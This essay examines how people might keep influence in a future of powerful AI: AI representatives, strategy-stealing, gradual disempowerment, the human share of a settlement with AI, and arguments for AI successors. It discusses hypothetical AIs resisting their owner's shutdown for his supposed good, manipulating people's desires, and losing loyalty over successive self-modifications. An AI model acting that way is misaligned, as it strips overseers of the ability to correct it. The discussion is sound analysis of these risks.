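Suppose ten million people want to live by the sea and there is room for one million. The AI could build new coastline for the other nine million, or it could make them prefer the mountains. If its only aim is for everyone to have what they want, both plans succeed, and the second probably takes fewer resources. An AI that served the wants people had when it was switched on would have no reason to change them, but it would give everyone's original self a veto, because it would keep serving those wants after people had learned better.

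Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies a related problem in AI agents. An agent that is still learning its values already has some, and these can make it unwilling to learn new ones or lead it to manipulate the learning process. He finds that the problem can be fully solved for agents that work with probabilities over possible sets of values, though he warns that this may be too restrictive. Such a solution would remove one motive for the AI to interfere, but it would not settle what the AI should do when people ask it to change their own desires.

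*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The two would be easier to tell apart if people's ultimate aims were separate from their opinions about how to achieve them, since the AI could protect the aims and let the opinions change with the evidence. But Carlsmith describes human beliefs, values and habits as "a jumbled, interconnected mess", whereas a machine might have its goal written in one identifiable place. Dave may not know whether he wants evenings with his daughter for their own sake or because they make him feel needed. If he asked the AI to make him feel less lonely when she was away, it would have to decide how much of his wish to see her it could safely remove.

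## Staying unmodified while an AI acts on one's behalf

If Dave refuses every upgrade and implant, a powerful AI could still earn money for him, bargain for him and protect him. He would be far less capable than the machines around him, a position Chalmers called inferiority, but he could stay as he was as long as his AI kept up with its rivals.

Dave would clearly still be human, and he would easily pass the tests of person and values because he would change only as people ordinarily do. He might not reach parity, though, because parity includes bargaining power. He would have that only if the AI could match its rivals and kept serving him while it did so.

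### Labour, values and the things people value

Carlsmith examined this arrangement in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what she values. The guard can be much stronger than the parent and still act on her care.

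Today the same person often does the work, benefits from it, and supplies the values that guide it. Carlsmith expects that to end, because in the long run machines will do almost every job more efficiently than a biological human can. He points out that the argument that customers will always want human priests and poets assumes there will still be humans with money to pay them. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, he very roughly equated the brain's computing power with that of one Nvidia H100 chip, and cited an estimate that the equivalent of about 4 million of these chips were already installed. Raw computing power is a poor measure of useful work, but factories can add chips much faster than people can raise children to working age.

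Human values need not lose too. Carlsmith describes a picture in which everyone has an AI assistant that makes money, fights off threats, and brings back resources for its owner to spend. He finds the picture strange and thinks it has many problems, but he takes the central idea seriously. Dave's AI could compete as hard as any other, and Dave could spend what it won on a house near his daughter.

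Dave's values remain in his head, where other people can influence them. A rival that couldn't outbid his AI might instead persuade Dave to want something else. The AI could protect him by screening what he read and whom he met, but then it would strongly influence what he came to want. The parent in Carlsmith's example doesn't have this problem, because the guard watches her children and doesn't control what she hears.

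### Copying a rival's strategy

Whether Dave's AI could keep up depends on an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. The second player therefore can't have such a strategy.

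Applied to AI, the assumption is roughly that good values don't put an agent at a disadvantage, because it can copy whatever its rivals do. Carlsmith's example is a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both need energy, factories and security, and can gather them in the same way. They differ only at the end, when the machine makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happy beings.

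Suppose AIs working for people start with 60 per cent of the world's wealth and AIs with other aims have 40 per cent. If each side can copy the other's methods, both should grow at the same rate, and the people's side will still have 60 per cent when the world is a million times richer. People collectively would then have close to parity in bargaining power without anyone modifying their mind or brain. This would not help a person who started with no wealth and no AI.

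The assumption is about what an AI could do if it had the right aim, so it leaves open whether engineers can give it that aim. Carlsmith calls the extra burden of doing so an alignment tax. He sets this burden aside to ask whether some values would still be at a disadvantage without it.

### Races that everyone would rather stop

Competition can be wasteful without favouring bad values over good ones. Arms races are an example, and they have the same form as the collective action problem that uploads faced over outsourcing. In Carlsmith's example, several parties race to settle as much of space as they can and burn up much of what they were racing for, though all of them would have preferred to go more slowly.

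An agreement to slow down would leave every party better off. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, partly because better technology may make promises more credible, though it may also help people cheat. Dave's AI could help by negotiating with the other AIs on his behalf.

Strategy stealing fails in a different way when one party has an advantage that the others can't copy without giving up what they care about. A treaty may not help then, because the party with the advantage doesn't want to stop using it.

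### Rivals whose methods a good agent cannot copy

Carlsmith's main example is an agent that values growth for its own sake. He calls such agents locusts, a name he came to regret because it makes them sound like pests. A paperclip maximiser wants galaxies to turn into paperclips, but a locust has no further use for a galaxy, so it might burn one to reach the next 1 per cent faster. That would put it one galaxy ahead for every hundred it crossed, and anyone who wanted to live in those galaxies could match its speed only by destroying them. The paperclip maximiser would agree to a truce because it also loses by burning galaxies, but the locust would refuse because it wants to burn them.

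Nobody knows whether burning a galaxy would bring any such advantage, since that depends on the physics of space travel and on how easily settlers could defend what they held. An AI that refuses to lie or steal for Dave may also lose to one that does both. The most effective strategy might require tyranny or a great deal of suffering, which Dave would count as a loss even if his side won. Carlsmith doubts that a century or so of success for liberal countries shows that no harsher system could beat them. He also thinks some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and that agents who don't stop to reflect may get ahead of those who do, even while making mistakes by their own standards.

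People are also fragile. Dave's AI has to keep him fed, housed and safe, while a rival AI may have nobody to look after. How much this matters depends on whether the cost grows with his wealth. Suppose Dave and a rival each start with 100 units and earn 10 per cent a year, and keeping Dave alive costs 1 unit a year. Dave's wealth never drops below 90 per cent of the rival's, because the fixed cost takes a smaller share of his wealth as he gets richer. If protecting him instead costs 1 per cent of his wealth every year, because his enemies' weapons improve as fast as his defences do, he has about 37 per cent as much as the rival after a century and 10 per cent after 230 years. Food and housing look like fixed costs, but the cost of defence could easily grow with his wealth.

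Someone in Carlsmith's audience objected that a failure of strategy stealing could disadvantage either side, since bad agents can also have scruples and weaknesses. Carlsmith agreed that he had made his case easier by choosing the rival from all possible value systems. Some possible rival will always have an advantage over Dave, but that rival may never exist. Carlsmith also doubts that competitors can be ranked from weakest to strongest, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore a more reasonable guess about the rivals Dave is likely to meet than about every rival he could meet.

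### Preventing the competition

The usual remedy is to stop the more competitive values from appearing, or from growing strong enough to matter. A government could forbid anyone to create an AI whose only goal is to grow. It could also limit reproduction, space settlement, technical progress or weapons production. Carlsmith finds such powers frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

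He isn't sure it could be done. Rulers would have to foresee threats that did not yet exist and prevent conflict among themselves. Threats might also be hard to recognise. An agent that seeks money for some good purpose may gradually come to want money for its own sake, and each step could make it a little more competitive. Anyone writing a law against locusts would have to decide how far along this path was too far.

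Even if central control could restrain competition, its harms might outweigh its benefits. People who argue for central control tend to picture the version they would like best, but Carlsmith warns that they may get a totalitarian state, or an incompetent one that protects itself from newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. Some control may be needed anyway, to stop people from creating minds that want others to suffer or using a technology that could destroy everything. In that case, the extra danger from restraining competition would be smaller than it first appears.

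The world left to competition could also be better than the word "locust" suggests. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that models itself. Carlsmith considers this an open question. He still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and concludes that the best futures would require restraining it a good deal, at least where power-seeking values are concerned. His position is close to Bostrom's case for a singleton, but he gives more weight to what could go wrong. Assadi's three ways of stopping the pressure would help Dave's AI as much as uploads. Without any of them, Dave would be relying on the AI's rivals having no decisive advantage.

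### Whether the representative would stay loyal

Dave's AI would have to repeatedly modify itself or build successors to keep up. Even if it were loyal to him today, a distant descendant might not be. An essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum argues that this problem could keep values and competition linked indefinitely. Its author puts the chance at more than 30 per cent, but doesn't claim to be confident.

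In Bostrom's scenario, uploads that work tirelessly have an advantage over those that make time for play. An agent that values pleasure could copy their strategy by working just as hard now and enjoying itself after it has won. But this works only if the winner still values pleasure, so the agent has to make sure that every later version of itself keeps the same values. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip these checks, experiment more freely with new designs, and send out copies without worrying that they may rebel.

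Even a small failure rate can make it likely that loyalty to Dave is eventually lost. Suppose each successor has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's loyalty to him. The chance that the loyalty survives 1,000 successors is then about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 100,000 handovers.

One reader of the essay replied that this degree of reliability should be achievable. A civilisation that takes stars apart for energy could devote ten times the necessary resources to checking a successor and hardly notice, whereas a successor that turned on its maker would be a catastrophe. The maker would also be better at designing minds than any human is, and it could examine its own workings. On this view, a handful of generations could solve the problem permanently.

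The author answered that each new design might need new methods of checking. An AI based on a neural network, which learns by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights, might want to make paperclips without knowing how its weights produce that desire, so it would have no simple way to copy the desire into a different kind of machine. Even if loyalty eventually becomes easy to preserve, the competition before then could last a very long time from the AIs' point of view and determine which values are left to preserve.

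The reader's reply is persuasive about a mature civilisation, but the author has the better case about the early period, when designs are new, moving fast brings the greatest advantage, and Dave's representative would be fighting for his share. The author also notes that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe. This is weak evidence about AI, because people partly inherit their values and resist being told what to want, whereas an AI's designers might choose its values from scratch.

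If values do stay tied to competition, the essay advises people to stop looking for a permanent servant and try to create a good successor, meaning an AI whose flourishing they would be glad of for its own sake. People raise children in roughly this way, passing on what they can and accepting that they cannot foresee the rest. Emulations would qualify, but the author doubts they will arrive in time. The author guesses that a future run by AIs that emerged from competition without careful design would be about 10 per cent as good as one in which humans stayed in control, and hopes such design could raise the figure. Someone who took this advice would be planning for a replacement they might welcome, but that would do little for Dave, who hired an AI so that he and his daughter would have a place in the future themselves.

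Competition might also reward loyalty, if the AIs had to cooperate. Beren Millidge, who argued that digital minds might develop friendship and fairness again, said in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that an agent can be more powerful than any other agent but less powerful than all the others combined. The others can then form a coalition against it, which gives even the strongest agent a reason to behave. But Millidge thinks such cooperation requires roughly equal power, which Dave would lack even if his AI had it. The AIs could keep all their promises to one another and still give very little weight to the people some of them originally served.

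### Losing influence while every AI obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if their AIs neither lose the contest nor stop caring about their owners. It argues that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they depend on people, and that this dependence has protected ordinary people's interests more than voting or consumer choice has.

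In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms need people's labour, and they need the same people to spend their wages. States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI did almost all the work, every state could end up in that position, with machines to collect its revenue and guard its ministries.

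Kulveit and colleagues stress that each AI could do exactly what its instructions required while all this happened. Suppose Dave tells his AI to increase his savings, and it invests in the most profitable firms, which happen to have replaced their staff and to sell mainly to other automated firms. Dave gets richer. Millions of other people give the same instruction, and before long most of the economy no longer needs workers or human customers, though nobody asked for that.

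People might remain comfortable but lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have more ways than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the states they live in. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid humans for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities. Using one institution to protect people from another may only move the problem. If a government taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

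Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge against relying on shares in the machines for protection. Millidge observes that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A landowner with a first-rate AI might have sold his fields and bought factories in time, so the example applies mainly to people who hold on to old assets. But outsiders might not be able to buy into the fastest-growing firms.

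Defenders of representation can also say that the story ignores what the representatives could do. An AI that understood what Dave wanted, instead of just following the words of one instruction, would see where all those investments were leading and warn him. It could then negotiate a common policy with everyone else's AIs. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that can argue for people's interests while staying competitive, along with faster democratic procedures and taxes on AI revenue, but they don't claim that this would be enough. Any rule that keeps people involved reduces profit somewhat, so firms will look for ways around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow faster.

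Carlsmith suggests that this kind of worry is clearest when we ask what competitive disadvantages good values would still have after technical alignment had succeeded. Part of the problem then looks like a race that everyone would rather stop, and good delegates could help stop it. The rest is harder, because a government that no longer needs its citizens may be satisfied with the result, and Dave's AI would have to offer it something in exchange for treating him well.

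One criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in accounts of this kind, including a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. If an accident, a shortage or a political revolt interrupted that progress, people would have a chance to respond while the economy still needed them. The possibility of an interruption makes the outcome less certain, though it would only help people who used it to change something.

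### Whether a person can have parity through a representative

Even if Dave's AI kept up with its rivals and shared his goals, he couldn't follow what it did. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on Christiano's post, argued that this creates a conflict within the plan. People make mistakes about their own interests and can't understand the subtlest strategies. An AI that does only what its owner understands and approves of therefore can't copy a rival's superhuman strategy, and will fall behind. It could keep up by copying the strategy, but then it would no longer be guided by what its owner actually thinks.

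Christiano replied that Dave would give the AI a general instruction rather than a specific one like starting a car company. He would tell it to gain influence that he could later use however he liked, and to make sure he stayed in control of it. The AI would interpret "in control" as Dave would after thinking the matter through, because Dave may currently be unable to tell whether he is in control.

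Dai saw a danger in this answer. Suppose Dave becomes frightened and tries to switch the AI off. If it believes he would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it may stop him. The AI might be right, since switching it off mid-negotiation could ruin him. But if his representative can overrule him for his own good, Dave is in much the same position as a ward with a guardian. Christiano expected a well-calibrated AI to be right on average about how far its owner wanted to be able to correct it, but Dave couldn't check this for himself.

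He could hire other AIs to check the first one. If each of three inspectors misses one betrayal in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same betrayal only once in a thousand. But if the same company trained all of them on the same data, they may share a blind spot, and all three could miss close to one in ten. Kulveit and colleagues expect that government officials reviewing an AI's decisions may also have to rely on more AI to understand them.

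People already depend on representatives whose reasoning they can't follow. Hardly any clients could check a tax lawyer's reasoning, but they usually have some protection. They can see whether they kept the house, compare notes with other clients, and replace a bad lawyer. They can also turn to courts and professional bodies, whose staff understand the work and are subject to the same laws as everyone else. Dave would be much safer with similar arrangements, particularly if he could move his wealth from one AI to another without the first one's permission. These arrangements would help less with harms that appeared only after decades, or that nobody but the AIs could recognise as harms.

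With such arrangements, Dave and his AI together could have parity in bargaining power, as a small country can with a powerful ally. Dave alone would still lack the speed and capacity, and he would keep his share of the power only as long as the AI kept following his instructions. That may be all he wants. He never cared about thinking a million times faster, and if the AI keeps its side of the bargain, he can spend his evenings with his daughter. Someone who wanted parity so that she could understand and help decide where the world was going would get much less from the arrangement, because even if the AI won every argument on her behalf, she would have to rely on its account of what was being argued.

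## Who would hold the human share of a settlement with AI

If Dave's AI bargained well, it might win him a place in a general settlement between people and AI systems. Suppose the settlement reserves for humans a tenth of all resources and a tenth of the votes on matters that affect everyone. Dave and some others later upload their minds and upgrade them far beyond the human range. Someone would then have to decide whether they still have a claim to the human share, or whether it belongs only to the people who stayed as they were.

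### Interests, votes and inheritance

Dave would probably ask for protection from harm, a vote, and his part of the reserved wealth. He could be entitled to one of these but not the others.

Protection from harm depends on whether an upgraded Dave's interests count, and they can count even if he isn't human. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) describes an imaginary case in which technology gives some chimpanzees roughly an adult human's capacity for autonomy and practical reasoning. If those capacities are the basis of "human" rights, as people often suppose, the chimpanzees would have those rights, and so would Dave. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

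*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) states two principles of this kind. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials and even if they came into existence in different ways. A perfect copy of Dave would therefore count as much as Dave, even if an engineer had made it an hour ago. Prinz could accept both principles and still doubt that anyone could know they applied to an upload.

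Votes usually go to members of the community that has to live with the decisions, not to everyone whose interests matter. A tourist's pain matters as much as a citizen's, but the tourist can't vote in the country she is visiting. Dave would therefore have to show that he still belonged to the human community.

Dave's claim to the wealth rests on what he held before the upgrade. It resembles a claim to an inheritance, which an heir can make without being the original owner. Even if the upgrade ended Dave's life, his successor could receive the wealth under his will, but nobody can leave a vote in a will. The dispute over whether a person survives enhancement therefore matters much more to Dave's vote than to his money.

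### A thousand people and nine thousand copies

Suppose the settlement gives 1,000 people equal shares. Later, 900 of them stay unmodified, while 100 upload and upgrade. One of the 100, Mara, makes 9,000 copies of herself, for a total of 10,000 minds. The table shows the percentage of the human share each group would hold under three rules.

| Rule | 900 unmodified people | 99 other upgraded people | Mara and her copies |
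|---|---|---|---|
| Only biological humans count | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Each original person's share passes to their continuers | 90 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Every mind of human origin counts equally | 9 | 0.99 | 90.01 |

Under the biological rule, the 100 lose everything they held the day before they upgraded. The rule also gives the 900 a reason to welcome each upgrade, since it leaves more for them. Under the rule of continuers, nobody loses anything when someone upgrades, but Mara and her copies must divide one share into 9,001 parts. If every mind counts equally, Mara can take nine tenths of the total by copying herself, although she began with the same share as everyone else and nobody agreed to the change.

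### Copies and votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans with similar powers. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit how many babies people made. Parents might have to put up a bond to cover each child's needs, or apply for a permit. If people could duplicate themselves, they would want to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". A remedy Shulman and Bostrom mention is to make creators share their voting power with their copies, as the rule of continuers does.

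An age limit would not be enough. Children in most countries wait about eighteen years to vote, but a copy is an adult from the start, and one that ran fast enough would live through eighteen years in less than a week. Mara could also make her copies just before a vote and delete them afterwards.

The copies can easily share a vote if it can be divided. If 5,001 of the 9,001 favour a proposal, Mara's lineage would cast about 0.56 of a vote for it and 0.44 against. But a copy might object to having only a nine-thousandth of a vote when it never asked to exist and can suffer as much as anyone. The best answer is to protect its interests in full while leaving its vote small. The settlement could forbid anyone to torture or delete it, and could require Mara to support it out of her own share.

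If everyone had to pay instead, the 900 could be ruined. Suppose the reserved share yields 1,000 units of income a year and a human needs half a unit to live. An equal payment gives each person one unit before the copying, but only a tenth of a unit to each mind afterwards. That is more than enough for a digital mind that is cheap to run, but a human would starve on it. Paying according to benefit would be even harsher on humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

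Limits on copying would not deal with every such claim. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating a single mind whose claim outweighs a human's with a crowd of minds whose claims outweigh humans' through numbers. Mara's copies are a case of the second kind, since none of them has a stronger claim than one of the 900. An upgraded mind that got a thousand times as much happiness as a human from the same resources would have a strong claim by itself. Anyone who wanted to protect the 900 from that mind would have to deny that resources should always go to whoever benefits most from them.

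### A rule based on values

The settlement might instead give the human share to whoever still holds human values. People want a human share partly so that some of the future reflects what they care about, and this rule would serve that aim. It would include an upgraded person who still loved his daughter and exclude one who cared only about theorems.

Applied evenly, the rule would also exclude some people who had never changed their bodies or brains. Suppose an examiner decides that 60 of the 100 upgraded originals and 850 of the 900 unmodified people still hold the values the settlement was meant to protect. The other 50 unmodified people may have stopped caring about strangers or joined a cruel sect. Few people think a citizen should lose her vote for that. If the examiner excuses the 50 because they are biologically human, the rule becomes a biological one with a values test for everyone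 else.

Every possible examiner also has a stake in the result. Under the rule of continuers, the unmodified people hold 90 per cent, and they could raise that to almost 94 per cent by disqualifying 40 of the upgraded. Upgraded examiners would want to pass themselves, and might no longer notice what they had lost. An AI examiner might belong to the other party to the settlement. A panel from both human groups would be safer if each group had to agree before anyone lost a share, but it would rarely exclude anyone.

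Candidates could also cheat. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design new minds to reliably support privileges for humans. The same techniques would let Mara adjust her copies until they gave the right answers. An AI built from scratch to love fairness, music and children could pass honestly. It might make an excellent neighbour or representative, but people who reserved a share for themselves would not expect the AI to be entitled to it.

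A stricter version would count an upgraded mind only to the extent that its experience resembled a human's. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* proposes valuing other minds this way. A commenter replies that, by the same reasoning, a species without humour would see no value in jokes. Forethought objects more broadly that a world where AI locked in something close to current values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. This is a strong reason not to fix one set of values for everybody, but a weaker objection to a settlement that reserves a tenth of the world for humans and leaves the rest open.

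Values are more useful for choosing a spokesman than for deciding who holds a share. If Dave were callous, the 900 could refuse to elect him as their spokesman and still let him keep his share, just as voters today reject candidates without taking their houses.

### Agar's case for staying human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives people a reason not to upgrade so far. He argues in *Humanity's End* (2010), which Falao (2016) examines in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, that radical enhancement would turn people into beings who were no longer properly human and who were alienated from themselves, from the people they loved, and from experiences that matter a great deal to humans. Agar calls his position species-relativism, which is roughly the view that an experience can have value for one species and none for another. For example, a runner who trains for years to finish a marathon would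 get little from the race if new legs let her finish it in half an hour.

Falao calls the argument circular, because being human does not oblige anyone to stay human. Our ancestors passed through many other states, and nothing shows that the present one is the best. Falao adds that nobody has a clear definition of "human". A person full of implants and artificial limbs could still have an ordinary human genome.

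The charge of circularity is fair if Agar's reason for staying human is only that we are human now. But he can instead appeal to what a particular person already loves. A runner who cares about the race has a reason to refuse enhanced legs, whether or not caring about races is part of human nature. This argument isn't circular, but it gives no reason to someone who finds marathons dull. Even if Agar is right that upgrading is a bad bargain, that doesn't justify taking anything from people who upgrade, since people don't lose their votes for making bad bargains.

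Falao thinks Agar could accept gradual enhancement over many generations. Parents and children would then remain similar enough to understand one another, but no one who signed the settlement would live to reach parity.

Shulman and Bostrom also attribute to Agar the argument that if upgraded beings had greater moral status, more power or more to gain from resources, their claims might override everyone else's, and humans would have reason not to create them. Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, discusses a similar fear, that beings of higher status would expose ordinary people to more harms that morality permits. Many people accept painful experiments on mice if they save human lives, and an upgraded being might view experiments on humans the same way. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts both that such beings are possible and that their existence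 would harm anyone. Douglas argues that this reply fails but offers a different one.

A settlement can reduce this danger without resolving the dispute over status. Its terms could guarantee every human the same safety and property regardless of their neighbours' moral rank, though someone would still have to enforce the guarantee. A contract between a rich man and a poor man similarly binds the rich man even if he thinks he is the better man.

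### Williams and the human prejudice

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a loyalty to humans that does not depend on their being the best sort of creature. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) explains that Williams held that being human is a morally relevant fact about us, a position he called humanism and others call speciesism. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he rejected the idea that people must justify their concern for one another from the point of view of the universe. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought a human who sided with the aliens would invite the question of whose side she was on.

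Julian Savulescu replied at length on behalf of those who favour enhancement. Patrone, who defends Williams, calls this reply the most thorough attack on Williams's argument. Savulescu's side thinks that species membership is morally irrelevant in itself and that appeals to humanity are a prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry, asking whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They recommend studying the many discredited arguments once used to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

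Even so, most people accept some partiality. A father may spend his savings on his own children when a stranger's children need the money more, and states look after their citizens before poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom point out that partiality based on shared lives would not exclude every digital mind. Someone may have closer ties to the AI she works with every day than to a human on the other side of the world. Such partiality would certainly not exclude Dave, who has a daughter among the 900.

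Partiality also has limits. The father may leave his own house to his children, but not his neighbour's. Similarly, the loyalty Williams describes could justify humans in reserving a share for themselves when they negotiate with AI systems, but it doesn't give the 900 a right to take back what Dave already held. It also helps less once people disagree about who "we" are, because the upgraded people, unlike the aliens in Williams's story, used to be part of the same human community.

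### What "human" should mean

The settlement's protections from harm should consider the interests of anyone who can suffer or has projects of their own, whether or not they count as human. This includes Mara's copies and AI systems that turn out to be conscious.

For the reserved wealth, "human" should mean an original person or a continuer of one. There should be one share for each original person, however many continuers they have. This respects what people held before they changed and gives nobody a reason to multiply. Children born later need a way to get shares too, but if each child received one automatically, Mara could fairly ask why her copies did not. The settlement could create a few new shares a year, at about the pace of human births, and let parents and copiers apply for them on equal terms.

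The same rule is a reasonable start for votes, but it would not protect unmodified people permanently. If 800 of the 900 later upgraded, the remaining 100 would hold only 10 per cent of the human vote, without anyone having cheated or made a copy. Upgraded people, who have no lungs, could then decide how clean the air should be. Decisions on a few subjects, such as air, farmland, medicine and the right to refuse an upgrade, should therefore need the consent of those who still have human bodies. Dave would have no vote on these for the same reason that a homeowner has no vote in a tenants' association. Excluding him would not imply that he was worth less or was no longer Dave.

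### People who would welcome successors

Some people don't think humans should insist on a share at all. In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised a symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

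Like many of his opponents, Faggella believes that conscious experience may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asks why people should stand in AI's way if it could carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that they can't imagine. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a worthy successor as one that would surpass the whole human race in ability, intelligence, power to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. Faggella thinks people will probably fade out soon after such AI arrives and will have little control over it, so they should try for "a nice way of bowing out".

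Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. The computer scientist Richard Sutton compares AIs to children, in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, and asks whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing. Hanson's description of AIs as humanity's descendants is similar. According to Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence, though the title makes the handover conditional on consciousness. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. This takes the rule of values or descent about as far as it can go, since by that standard a library that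 outlived its readers would also keep the human spirit alive.

Faggella's definition is weakest on consciousness. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability, but a very capable machine might feel nothing. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an AI with no experience, art or interest in philosophy that kills everyone and fills the galaxy with paperclips. Faggella would presumably not call it worthy, but he would need to know whether a successor was conscious before handing anything over, and nobody yet knows how to tell.

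Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good reply to the claim that people have a duty to give way, though an AI with experiences could make the same argument about itself. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that people find the risks of AI painful to think about, and that welcoming replacement relieves the pain. He may be right about why the idea spreads, but that wouldn't make it false. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, raises the more practical question of what role most people's consent would play. She is writing about people in San Francisco who want humanity to survive but would let an AI direct its future, and the question applies even more strongly to those who don't mind if humanity disappears. Faggella's freedom to give up his own share doesn't extend to the share of Dave's daughter.

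A compromise would give both sides most of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that benefit enormously, and giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans the rest. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible should find the last option about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Most humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because the world would be so much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times today's total wealth. Someone strictly maximising happiness could object that, in a world of a trillion digital minds, the humans' 0.01 per cent would have supported another 100 million of them. But few people who care about being a worthy ancestor would refuse to give up so little to spare everyone who already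 exists.

In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Carlsmith gives a different answer to the question of what should come next. He describes a civilisation growing wiser, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly. Existing people could belong to such a successor.

### People who decline to upgrade

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the debate about Faggella distracts from people who reject his view but still expect transformed humans to run the world. Torres, a severe critic of both groups, grants that one can want transformed humans to exist without wanting them to replace everyone else, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because the successors would have no reason to keep unmodified people, who would use up land and energy without being useful to them.

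This goes too far if it means that nobody supports people who are no use to them. Shulman and Bostrom mention the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family as minorities that societies protect at considerable expense. But these minorities have relied on a majority of humans, many of whom expect to grow old themselves. Upgraded people would not expect to become unmodified again. A settlement would therefore have to make everyone else's security depend on protecting the 900, for example by having the same courts and property rules cover both groups. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. Critics could object that these minds had been designed to agree, and the 900 would depend on them to design their own successors with the same care.

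Copying could also make a generous promise nearly worthless to unmodified people. Suppose humans hold the 0.01 per cent, worth a hundred times today's wealth, and every mind of human origin gets an equal part of it. If Mara makes nine million copies instead of 9,000, the 900 unmodified people receive about 0.01 per cent of the human share. Together they would have one per cent of the wealth the original 1,000 people started with. This could happen even if AI representatives bargained brilliantly for them, because the settlement would count every copy as human.

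Some of the 900 may have been unable to upgrade rather than unwilling. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* predicts that the rich would keep most people from merging with AI, and a biologist at Faggella's event told Samuel that only a select group would make the transition. If 600 of the 900 refused an upgrade and 300 could never afford one, the 300 have an additional claim to help with the cost. Both groups need to be able to choose an upgrade later, since a person who refuses at thirty may want one at eighty. They also need a workable life if they never upgrade. If every job, school and clinic required an upgrade, Dave's daughter could refuse one only by giving up work, education and medical care.
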